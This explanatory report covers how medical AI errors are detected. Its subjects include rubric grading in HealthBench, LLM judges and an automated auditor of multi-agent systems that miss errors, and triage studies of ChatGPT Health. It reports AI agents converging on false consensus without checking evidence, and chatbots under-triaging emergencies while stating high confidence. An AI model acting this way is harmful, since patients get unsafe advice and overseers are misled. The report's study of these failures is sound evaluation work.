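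The planted-error trials provide little evidence of how well panel reviewers would detect errors. The Kenyan physicians who assessed AI Consult, unlike the physicians in those trials, had no patient waiting and did not have to make their own diagnosis. None of the planted-error trials tested the same altered recommendations on physicians whose only task was to find the errors. That comparison would show how many of the errors were hard to recognise and how many the physicians missed because they were busy with something else.

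Seeing the AI's answer first, or another reviewer's verdict as in ClinEdge, can still sway assigned reviewers, so they too should begin by deciding what the answer ought to contain. No hospital can review every patient's case this way. Amoei and colleagues propose that reviewers concentrate on cases with warning signs instead of checking a fixed share. For example, the patient may have a rare, atypical or urgent illness. The AI's output may cite a source that does not support its claim, agree with an unsafe assumption in the question, or change when the same question is run again. If the AI confidently and consistently omits something in an ordinary-looking case, none of these signs appear, so the hospital would also need to review some cases at random.

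## Whether automatic grading can replace physician review

Developers need to grade far more AI answers than physicians have time to read. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and about 57,000 grading criteria. Checking ten models against every criterion takes more than 570,000 judgments. At 30 seconds each, these would take a physician about 4,800 hours. Developers therefore have another AI model, called an LLM judge, do the grading. The judge receives the question, the answer, and either a reference answer or a rubric, and returns a structured verdict (*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, 2026). In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI grading of more than 9,000 pairs of HealthBench answers cost only $631.

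A physician reviewer can object to anything in an answer, whereas an automatic grader with a rubric only checks whether the answer meets the listed criteria. Errors that the rubric doesn't cover can therefore leave the score unchanged.

### How HealthBench works

According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench. Each conversation has its own rubric, with about 11 criteria on average, and each criterion adds or deducts up to 10 points. GPT-4.1 checks separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

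In an invented example, a parent asks about a child with a fever. A rubric gives 10 points for listing the signs that call for emergency care, 6 for asking the child's age and 4 for recommending fluids, and deducts 8 for recommending antibiotics. An answer that lists the emergency signs and recommends fluids but does not ask the child's age scores 14/20, or 70%. If it also recommended antibiotics, it would score 6/20, or 30%.

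Physicians wrote about 86% of the criteria for one specific conversation each. The rest come from 34 general criteria, each of which applies to a conversation if at least two-thirds of the physicians consulted considered it relevant.

### How well the AI grader agrees with physicians

The HealthBench paper compares GPT-4.1's verdicts on the general criteria with those of physicians, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the topic. The HealthBench paper reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between GPT-4.1 and physicians and among physicians. By these measures, the AI grader agrees with a physician about as well as another physician would.

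Agreement between physicians is not a very high standard for automatic grading to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so their 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

Overly strict or lenient physicians explain little of this disagreement. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28% of the cases with these problems, compared with 13% of the cases without any uncertainty and 13% of those where the conversation was complete but the medicine was uncertain. Better-written test cases would therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although these problems account for only about 3% of its variation.

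Results elsewhere are mixed. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared an AI judge with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts each and found an average macro F1 of 0.826. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real cases in which AI evaluators' ratings differed substantially from those of more than 400 physicians. It also cites a study in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. *AI Consilium* recommends testing a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that agrees well with them on one may not on another.

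LLM judges have particular difficulty detecting omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on finding incomplete answers in HealthBench and a second, clinician-annotated collection. Their AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, at best slightly better than guessing. A clinic could not use these judges to decide which answers need a physician's attention, because clinicians would still have to read most of the collection to catch 90% of the incomplete answers.

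### One error inserted into an otherwise unchanged answer

Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer becomes dangerous. They listed 13 types of medical error from published research and revised the list with clinicians. OpenAI's o3 model answered 500 HealthBench questions. For each answer, two other models identified which types of error could occur in it, and a third inserted a single error and left the rest of the text unchanged. A program checked that the edit was small, and another model checked that the error was present and could matter to a patient. GPT-4.1 then scored both versions with the same rubric. The main comparison covers 1,921 pairs of answers.

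In the paper's opening example, an answer with a safe instruction and an answer with a dose a hundred times too high receive indistinguishable scores. The invented rubric for the feverish child shows how this can happen. Suppose the answer that scored 70% also recommends a normal paracetamol dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If it instead recommended 1,500 milligrams per kilogram, following it could kill the child, but it would still score 70% because no criterion mentions paracetamol.

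Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a paired AUROC. It resembles the AUC for image classifiers, but it compares two versions of the same answer instead of two randomly chosen scans. A pair counts as 1 if the original scores higher, as a half if the scores are equal, and as 0 if the altered version scores higher. The paired AUROC is the average over all pairs. With W wins for the original and T ties among N pairs, it is

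paired AUROC = (W + ½T) / N

If the original scores higher than the altered version in three of ten pairs, ties in six and scores lower in one, the paired AUROC is (3 + ½ × 6) / 10 = 0.6. A value of 1 means that the original always scores higher, while 0.5 means that the scores favour neither version, either because every pair is tied or because wins and losses cancel out.

The result on HealthBench was almost the same as in this example. Farrow and colleagues also tested LiveMedBench, which uses cases from online medical discussions, and HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians' work.

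| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered version scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common outcome on all three. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably in part because its rubrics have only about two criteria per question.

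Even the 31.1% may overstate how often the HealthBench rubrics registered the error, because the grader is somewhat inconsistent. When Farrow and colleagues repeated the grading on another day, 13% of the pairs had a different outcome. If the 11.2% of cases in which the altered version won were all due to this inconsistency, about as many of the original's wins probably were too, and the rubrics would have registered only about 20% of the errors.

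GPT-4.1 is also an old model. On another set of altered answers, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at telling wrong doses from right ones, with a paired AUROC of 0.630 compared with 0.555 for GPT-4.1. But it did no better on wrong numerical thresholds, and ties remained its most common outcome.

### Would the inserted errors matter to a patient?

A tie is a failure of grading only if the error matters. Farrow and colleagues therefore showed 117 of the HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. For each pair, two reviewers independently judged whether the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews.

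The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs, or 69.2%. These figures imply that both said yes for 76 pairs, both said no for five, and they disagreed on 36. Chance alone would produce about 68% agreement, so kappa is close to zero, while Gwet's AC1 is about 0.55. The 80.3% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of inserted errors that matter.

Most of the disagreement concerned errors that add something to an answer or make it sound more certain. In one pair, the altered answer cited an invented study in support of a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist said this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to have the operation. Agreement was 36% on the four error types of this kind and 84% on the other nine. For example, both reviewers recognised the danger when an altered answer recommended aspirin instead of paracetamol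 or ibuprofen for a child's earache, and one named Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness.

The reviewers saw the two versions side by side with the altered passage highlighted. Their verdicts therefore show how serious the errors were, but not how many a physician would notice unaided.

### Why a fixed list misses so many errors

Farrow and colleagues had three AI models identify which question-specific criteria concerned the changed part of each answer. For 66% of the altered answers, no criterion did. The table compares this figure with the reviewers' verdicts and the rubric scores for each type of error.

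| Inserted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Altered answers with no relevant criterion | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.77 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 0.76 |
| Over-triage (advice that is too urgent) | 72% | 47% | 0.68 |
| Omission | 94% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.59 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 64% | 0.55 |
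| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 0.54 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 0.54 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.52 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 0.52 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.52 |
| Failure to ask for information | 56% | 33% | 0.34 (only six pairs) |

Every reviewer who judged a wrong dose or a wrong threshold, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, said the error could change the patient's care. Yet the rubric scores barely changed for either kind of error, so disagreement about trivial errors cannot explain the poor result.

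A physician writing a rubric about chest pain can catch under-triage with a criterion that the answer should send the patient to hospital, but cannot foresee every drug an AI system might mention or every wrong dose. In a later test, Farrow and colleagues found about 32 checkable claims in an average HealthBench answer, almost three times the number of criteria in an average rubric, and each claim can be wrong in many ways.

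Longer rubrics alone do not make automatic grading better at detecting errors. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the paired AUROC was no higher, because criteria unrelated to the error favoured the altered version about as often as the original. A criterion that states the fact in question does help. Farrow and colleagues showed this with MedHallu, a separate collection of correct and false medical answers. They used detailed rubrics that an AI system had written with access to the source material. On the hardest cases, the paired AUROC was 0.792. Without the criteria that checked specific facts, it fell to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

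A high HealthBench score is therefore good evidence that a model meets the criteria physicians thought to include in the rubrics, but weak evidence that its doses are right. This also matters for training, because some developers reward models for high rubric scores. Farrow and colleagues cite a study in which such training made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

### Remedies and their price

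Developers could add criteria for known errors. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error types into a criterion, such as "recommends the correct treatment, but the wrong dosage". The grader then caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 86.4% of the over-triage, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses and 2.2% of the omissions.

The grader caught invented studies largely because it tended to call studies fabricated whether or not they were real. When the team replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader still called 29 of them fabricated, in one case because 2026 was "in the future". It also rejected eight of ten older real studies. A developer who used this criterion would penalise models for citing genuine research.

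The other remedy is to search for evidence. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 pairs of original and altered answers that the rubrics had scored equally. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, searched Google for each claim and judged whether the results supported it. The system picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged claims as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were false, so some of these flags may have been justified.

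The search would save physicians little work if most of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers contain an error of this kind. The search would flag about 8 of the 10 and about 50 of the other 90, so a physician would have to read about 58 answers to find about 8 errors. The search also cannot detect omissions, because a missing warning leaves no claim to look up, so the team left them out of this test.

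LLM judges can detect some errors only if they see more than the final answer. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) studied AI agents that look up results and propose orders in a simulated health record. Ghafouri created 416 faulty runs by inserting single errors into correct ones, for example by deleting the blood test that should come before a potassium order. When six LLM judges saw only the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left this answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data in the record, they flagged runs with such errors about 81 percentage points more often than correct runs, and the share of correct runs they flagged fell to 7%.

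The judges and a rule-based program with access to the full record together caught 97% of the inserted errors. The program checks for much the same mistakes that Ghafouri inserted, such as a wrong patient, a wrong dose or a skipped test, so the figure probably does not apply to errors that no rule covers. Automatic checks could still take over much of the reviewing for routine orders with clear rules.

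### An automated auditor for teams of AI agents

In some medical AI systems, several copies of an LLM play different specialists and discuss a patient, as in a case conference. In many of these systems, another copy then writes the conclusion. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, built an automated auditor for these systems, and its judgments came close to the consensus of human experts.

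The auditor, based on Gemini 3 Flash, read the discussion at set points and answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of failure. It did not grade the final diagnosis. The questions included whether an agent had described something that was not in the scan, whether a reviewer had merely repeated an earlier opinion, and whether the conclusion followed the "radiologist" without any check of the image.

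To test the auditor, Zhu and colleagues selected 400 of its verdicts, half of them "failure" and half "no failure". Three medical experts judged each item without knowing the auditor's verdict, and their majority view served as the reference standard. The auditor's average sensitivity was 0.965 and its average specificity 0.808. It missed six failures and raised 48 false alarms. Agreement among the experts was moderate to good (kappa = 0.631).

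The high sensitivity depends partly on how the team chose the sample. Among the 200 items that the auditor had passed, the experts found six failures, or 3%. Among the 200 it had flagged, they confirmed 152, or 76%. If the auditor read 1,000 steps of real discussions and flagged only 50, then at the same rates 38 of those flags would be correct, but the 950 steps it passed would contain about 28 more failures. Its sensitivity would be about 57%. When failures are rare, the auditor may therefore miss a much larger share of them than it did in this sample.

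The auditor also did best on questions that it could answer from the transcript. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.974 for judging whether an agent's specialty suited the task, but 0.743 for judging whether an agent had stated false facts about the case or the image. The second task is closer to what a physician does when checking an AI diagnosis, so the auditor's good average is consistent with the poor results of the rubric study.

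### False consensus among AI agents

Zhu and colleagues ran the auditor on 14,400 cases from six team designs. They call it false consensus when agents agree because they adopted one another's views without checking the evidence. Separate AI systems can also make the same mistake, but these agents read each other's answers, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model in this study.

In one case, the agents were answering a question about a pathology image. One agent initially chose the right option but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the picture as an operation. The others accepted this description, and the team unanimously chose the wrong answer. In another case, the agent playing a radiologist recognised that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two other agents considered them normal, and the conclusion followed the majority.

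The auditor found that a correct minority had been overruled in this way in 5.1% of cases. In 28.8%, the conclusion relied on an agent's role instead of the evidence. Agents repeated their initial views in 98.4% of cases, which is not always a fault, since an agent that was right from the start has little reason to change its answer. The auditor's false alarms may inflate all three figures.

AI agents can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one cancer case, three "specialists" chose the same option but staged the lymph nodes by contradictory rules, and the agent that wrote the conclusion treated the contradiction as a difference in terminology. A physician who saw only the final answer would have had no reason to suspect that they disagreed.

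The discussions did not reliably improve accuracy either. On 100 questions about medical research, GPT-5.2 alone answered 77 correctly, and the six teams built from it answered between 67 and 72. On 100 questions about radiology images, Gemini 3 Flash alone answered 69 correctly, and its teams answered between 72 and 79. Some of these differences could be due to chance. A hospital should therefore not treat a unanimous team of five agents as five opinions, unless the transcript shows that each agent went back to the scan or record separately.

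## Why routine use rarely reveals these errors

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by comparing AI outputs with answers they had established separately. A hospital using an AI program in routine care has no such answer for most patients. It has records, patient complaints and staff reports, but an error may not appear in any of them.

### One missed stroke in the hospital's data

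In a hypothetical case, a 56-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with sudden dizziness and vomiting. An AI adviser reads the notes and suggests an inflamed inner-ear nerve, which usually gets better on its own. The doctor agrees, treats her nausea and sends her home. In fact she has had a small stroke in the part of the brain that controls balance. Nobody suspects a stroke, so she doesn't get an MRI scan, and the doctor records an inner-ear problem as the final diagnosis.

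At the end of the month, the hospital compares the AI's suggestions with the doctors' final diagnoses. The two match in her case, so the hospital counts it as a success for the AI. The hospital will discover the missed stroke only if she returns there with a larger one and a doctor links the two visits in the record. If she recovers and only feels a little unsteady, probably nobody will ever diagnose the stroke.

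Rastall warns that an AI trained on such records will learn to repeat doctors' mistakes, because hospitals seldom label them as mistakes. In his view, the AI can never be more accurate than the health system that produced the records. This limit is less strict for LLMs, which also learn from textbooks and research. But if the hospital tests an LLM against its own records, the model will score lower for correctly flagging the stroke as a possibility.

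Doctors notice some AI errors quickly. Rastall gives the example of a program from the software company Epic that failed to detect many cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors noticed because the patients were in hospital and deteriorated fast. The woman with the stroke may never deteriorate, and if she does, she will be at home, where her doctors won't see it.

### Verification bias

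Doctors mostly scan patients when they suspect a stroke or the diagnostic software flags one. If the hospital calculates the software's accuracy from the scanned patients alone, the result has verification bias, because most of the strokes the software missed are in patients nobody scanned.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 dizzy patients have a stroke. The AI flags 100 patients, 30 of whom have a stroke, and the hospital scans all 100. It also scans 90 of the 900 patients the AI cleared and finds 2 of the 20 strokes the AI missed.

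| | Strokes | Strokes flagged by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 50 | 30 | 60% | 93% |
| The 190 scanned patients | 32 | 30 | 94% | 56% |

The hospital believes that the AI finds nearly every stroke but raises too many false alarms. The obvious response would be to make the AI less sensitive, but it would then miss even more strokes.

If the hospital picked the 90 cleared patients at random, it can correct the figure. They are a tenth of all cleared patients, so the two strokes among them suggest about 20 in total, though with so few cases the true total could be anywhere from 2 to about 70. If doctors instead chose the 90 because they were worried about them, those patients were probably at higher risk than the rest, and multiplying by ten would overestimate the number of missed strokes.

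### How many clean records are enough?

A hospital may also ask physicians to review a random sample of records. If they find no severe error in n records, the true rate could still be above zero. When a share p of all records contains a severe error, the chance of drawing n records without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

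(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Records reviewed, no severe error found | Highest plausible rate | Severe errors still possible in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Three hundred clean records therefore exclude only rates above 1%, and only if the reviewers recognise every severe error. If they recognise only 60%, the limit rises to about 5/n, and they need 500 clean records to exclude the same rates. If the record contains no trace of the error, as with the missed stroke, reading more records won't reveal it.

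Waiting for errors to surface on their own is even less informative. Suppose an AI program misses a serious disease 100 times in 10,000 uses, and staff eventually link one in ten of these misses to the AI. They would know of 10 misses and might estimate the rate at 1 in 1,000 instead of the true 1 in 100. If the uses and misses are spread equally across 20 hospitals, each hospital has five misses. The chance that a given hospital links none of its five to the AI is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about 12 of the 20 hospitals would have no known AI error.

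Counts of known errors can't show which of two products is safer, because staff may identify a larger share of one product's errors. A program with 100 misses and one with 50 would both have 10 known cases if staff identified one in ten of the first program's misses and one in five of the second's.

### What adverse-event reports contain

In the United States, manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

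*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 AI devices and the 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one report per device. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies bacteria and a home blood-sugar meter, account for 594 of the reports. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may report more diligently. The number of reports also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how often people use each device.

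The reports leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 states where the event happened, and about a third give no date. Two are classified as deaths, but according to both, the device had no known part in the death. In another case, a patient developed severe chest pain after a heart-scan analysis from the company HeartFlow came back negative, and another scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues want independent investigators to examine serious cases, because regulators currently have to accept such explanations without verifying them.

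Other researchers reach different totals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The databases have no codes that mark a device as AI, so researchers search for product names and screen many of the results by hand, which probably explains part of the difference. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. Staff presumably catch more errors than they let through, so the low share of near misses suggests they seldom report the ones they catch.

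### Why a report seldom blames the AI's answer

A wrong answer often doesn't count as a malfunction. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out to be healthy, it may have worked properly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance when only 30 have the disease. The fault is obvious across the group, but no single patient's case would justify a report.

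The doctor's role also hides the AI's part in an error. In the case of the missed stroke, the doctor made the final diagnosis, so anyone who discovered the miss would probably record it as the doctor's mistake, especially if the hospital had not saved the AI's suggestion. Doctors who find a program useless may also stop looking at it, which Babic and colleagues note would not normally lead to a report.

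Recalls provide somewhat firmer evidence, because a company has to acknowledge a problem. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) by August 2024, typically 15 months after authorisation. They recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but 2.1% of software-only devices. This difference may arise because hardware adds parts that can break, but also because a broken part is easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis.

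For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no FDA adverse-event report and no safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched. Unless their search by product name missed some entries, these databases contained no warning for about half of the devices before companies recalled them.

Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After accounting for other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping ranges. A missing study therefore only weakly predicts a recall.

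These figures cover only products that the FDA has authorised as medical devices. Toro-Tobon (2026) points out in *Clinician in the loop* that the generative AI doctors use in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated.

### When the developer changes the model

Even a well-measured error rate applies only to the version reviewers tested. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Online services can change faster. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns* reports that OpenAI describes the model behind ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, as continuously updated. In January 2026 the service ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports that by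 July, paying users received GPT-5.6 Sol and others GPT-5.5 Instant.

An update may remove old errors, add new ones, or do both. Suppose a hospital reviews 300 records over six months and finds no severe errors, but the developer replaces the model after three months. Only about 150 of the records come from the current model, which raises the highest plausible rate of severe errors from 1% to 2%. If the developer didn't announce the change, the hospital will keep quoting 1%.

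Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months if they have substantially changed a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. Hospitals could also require developers to announce every new version in advance, and could save the version number with each AI output.

### The legal risk of overruling the AI

Disagreements between a doctor and an AI could help a hospital find errors, because each one is a case worth checking. But doctors may have a legal reason to avoid disagreeing. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. When the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that flagged the abnormality, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time for the brain bleed and 78.7% for the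 cancer. They did so less often when the AI had also missed it, or when they learned the AI's error rate.

These trials were simulated, and in both scenarios the doctor was wrong to overrule the AI. Courts have so far set few precedents. A doctor who rightly ignores a false alarm is unlikely to end up in court, but cannot know in advance that the alarm is false. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who considers a lump in the thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Following the AI may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer.

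Cautious doctors would therefore order more tests for patients the AI flags but not for those it clears, which would make verification bias worse. Doctors also have less to fear from an error that the AI shares, and the hospital then has no disagreement between doctor and AI to check.

*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Such a law would not obviously help a doctor who overrules correct advice, because the AI did not cause that injury. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong seems more useful, but someone must first measure its error rate in actual use.

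### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

When patients consult a chatbot on their own, there is usually no medical record of the advice and no clinician who might question it. A few cases become public through lawsuits. eWeek mentions a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. That claim was possible only because someone made the right diagnosis and connected the delay with the chatbot.

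Researchers therefore mostly test chatbots with invented patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, done within days of the service's launch in January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results, and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the symptoms. For each of the resulting 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

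Three physicians independently decided which option was right for each case, using published guidelines. They agreed closely (kappa 0.90), but all three were authors of the study and one had compiled the guidelines for the others, so a separate panel might have agreed less.

ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, rather than emergency care, in 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%). It also told 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. In a separate test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it recommended emergency care in all 128 responses.

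The 64 emergency responses cover only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one of these answers, ChatGPT Health correctly identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. A patient might find the wrong conclusion more convincing because the answer discusses the danger.

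Another failure would be invisible to anyone who had only one conversation. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking an overdose, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results.

### OpenAI's reply and a test of the method

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study does not reflect how people usually discuss health with ChatGPT and gives a misleading picture of its performance. The company also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time.

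Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave the same 60 cases to six other leading models, but not to ChatGPT Health. Each model received every case in the original wording and in a patient's own words. It answered each version both by choosing a letter and in prose, usually with a repeat run. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

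| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | letter, with explanation and confidence rating | 17% |
| Original | prose | 35% |
| Patient's own words | prose | 50% |
| Patient's own words | letter only | 21% |

When answering in prose, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department at once if, for example, a home test showed high ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis. None of the four options matches that advice. The two LLM graders classed it as "within 24 to 48 hours", so it counted as an error. A physician who checked two such answers considered both safe and appropriate. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

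The 52% rests on two illnesses, one of which physicians disagree about, and on a format that does not allow the chatbot to ask questions, so it is not an estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. But the criticism does not show that the service is safe. Different models may do better than the one Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, and all six models still had trouble with the asthma case when it lacked test results. Conditional advice also protects patients only if they read all of it and act on it.

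Newer chatbots still under-triage some patients. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Asking a chatbot how sure it is does little to reveal these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 under-triaged emergencies that had a confidence rating. They did the same in 95.6% of all rated answers, so the rating did almost nothing to distinguish under-triaged emergencies from other answers.

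### What real users leave out

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health complete, well-ordered descriptions, which patients seldom write. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people write the descriptions. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, name the possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each situation, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a comparison group, whatever they would normally use at home.

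| | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| By the LLM, given the full written case | 91–99% |
| By the LLM, in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants did not tell the LLM all the symptoms. In 16 of 30 closely read conversations, the opening message was incomplete, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The rest of the loss occurred after the LLM had named a relevant condition. It usually suggested wrong ones too, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also matter. When two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, the LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

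Participants who used an LLM chose the right course of action no more often than the comparison group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, concludes that patients should not currently use public LLMs for diagnosis or triage. But most of the comparison group also chose the wrong course of action, so avoiding chatbots would not solve the problem. The three models are also now old, and the participants were reading about symptoms they didn't have. Newer models may draw out more information from patients. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of the prose answers asked the patient at least one question.

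The missing symptoms also limit what a developer can learn from past conversations. Bean and colleagues had written the cases, so they could see what participants left out. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. Review on that scale should reveal wrong doses and missing warnings. But if a real user types "bad headache" and doesn't mention that it began within seconds, a physician reading the conversation will probably find advice to rest reasonable.

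### What better monitoring would cost

A hospital can have physicians review a random sample of AI outputs, as the Kenyan panel did. If two physicians each spend ten minutes on a record, 300 records take 100 hours, which a large hospital could manage once or twice a year. To rule out error rates above 0.1%, the hospital would need 3,000 error-free records and 1,000 hours, and would have to repeat the review after every major update. Sampled review is therefore practical for severe errors that affect one patient in 100, but hardly for those that affect one in 1,000.

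Hospitals that use the same product could pool their reviews. If one hospital reviews 50 records and finds no severe errors, it can rule out only error rates above about 6%. If 20 hospitals each do the same, their 1,000 records together rule out average rates above 0.3%. The hospitals would have to use the same version of the software and agree on what counts as a severe error, and a low average would not rule out a high rate at one of them.

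Record review would not find the woman's stroke, though, because the hospital would need to know what happened to her afterwards. Rastall recommends following patients across health systems. A health authority could, for example, count strokes within 30 days among patients whom emergency departments sent home with an inner-ear diagnosis. If 60 of 10,000 such patients had a stroke, when 10 would be normal for their age, about 50 of the strokes would probably be linked to a missed diagnosis. Physicians would then have to read only 60 records to check whether the AI contributed.

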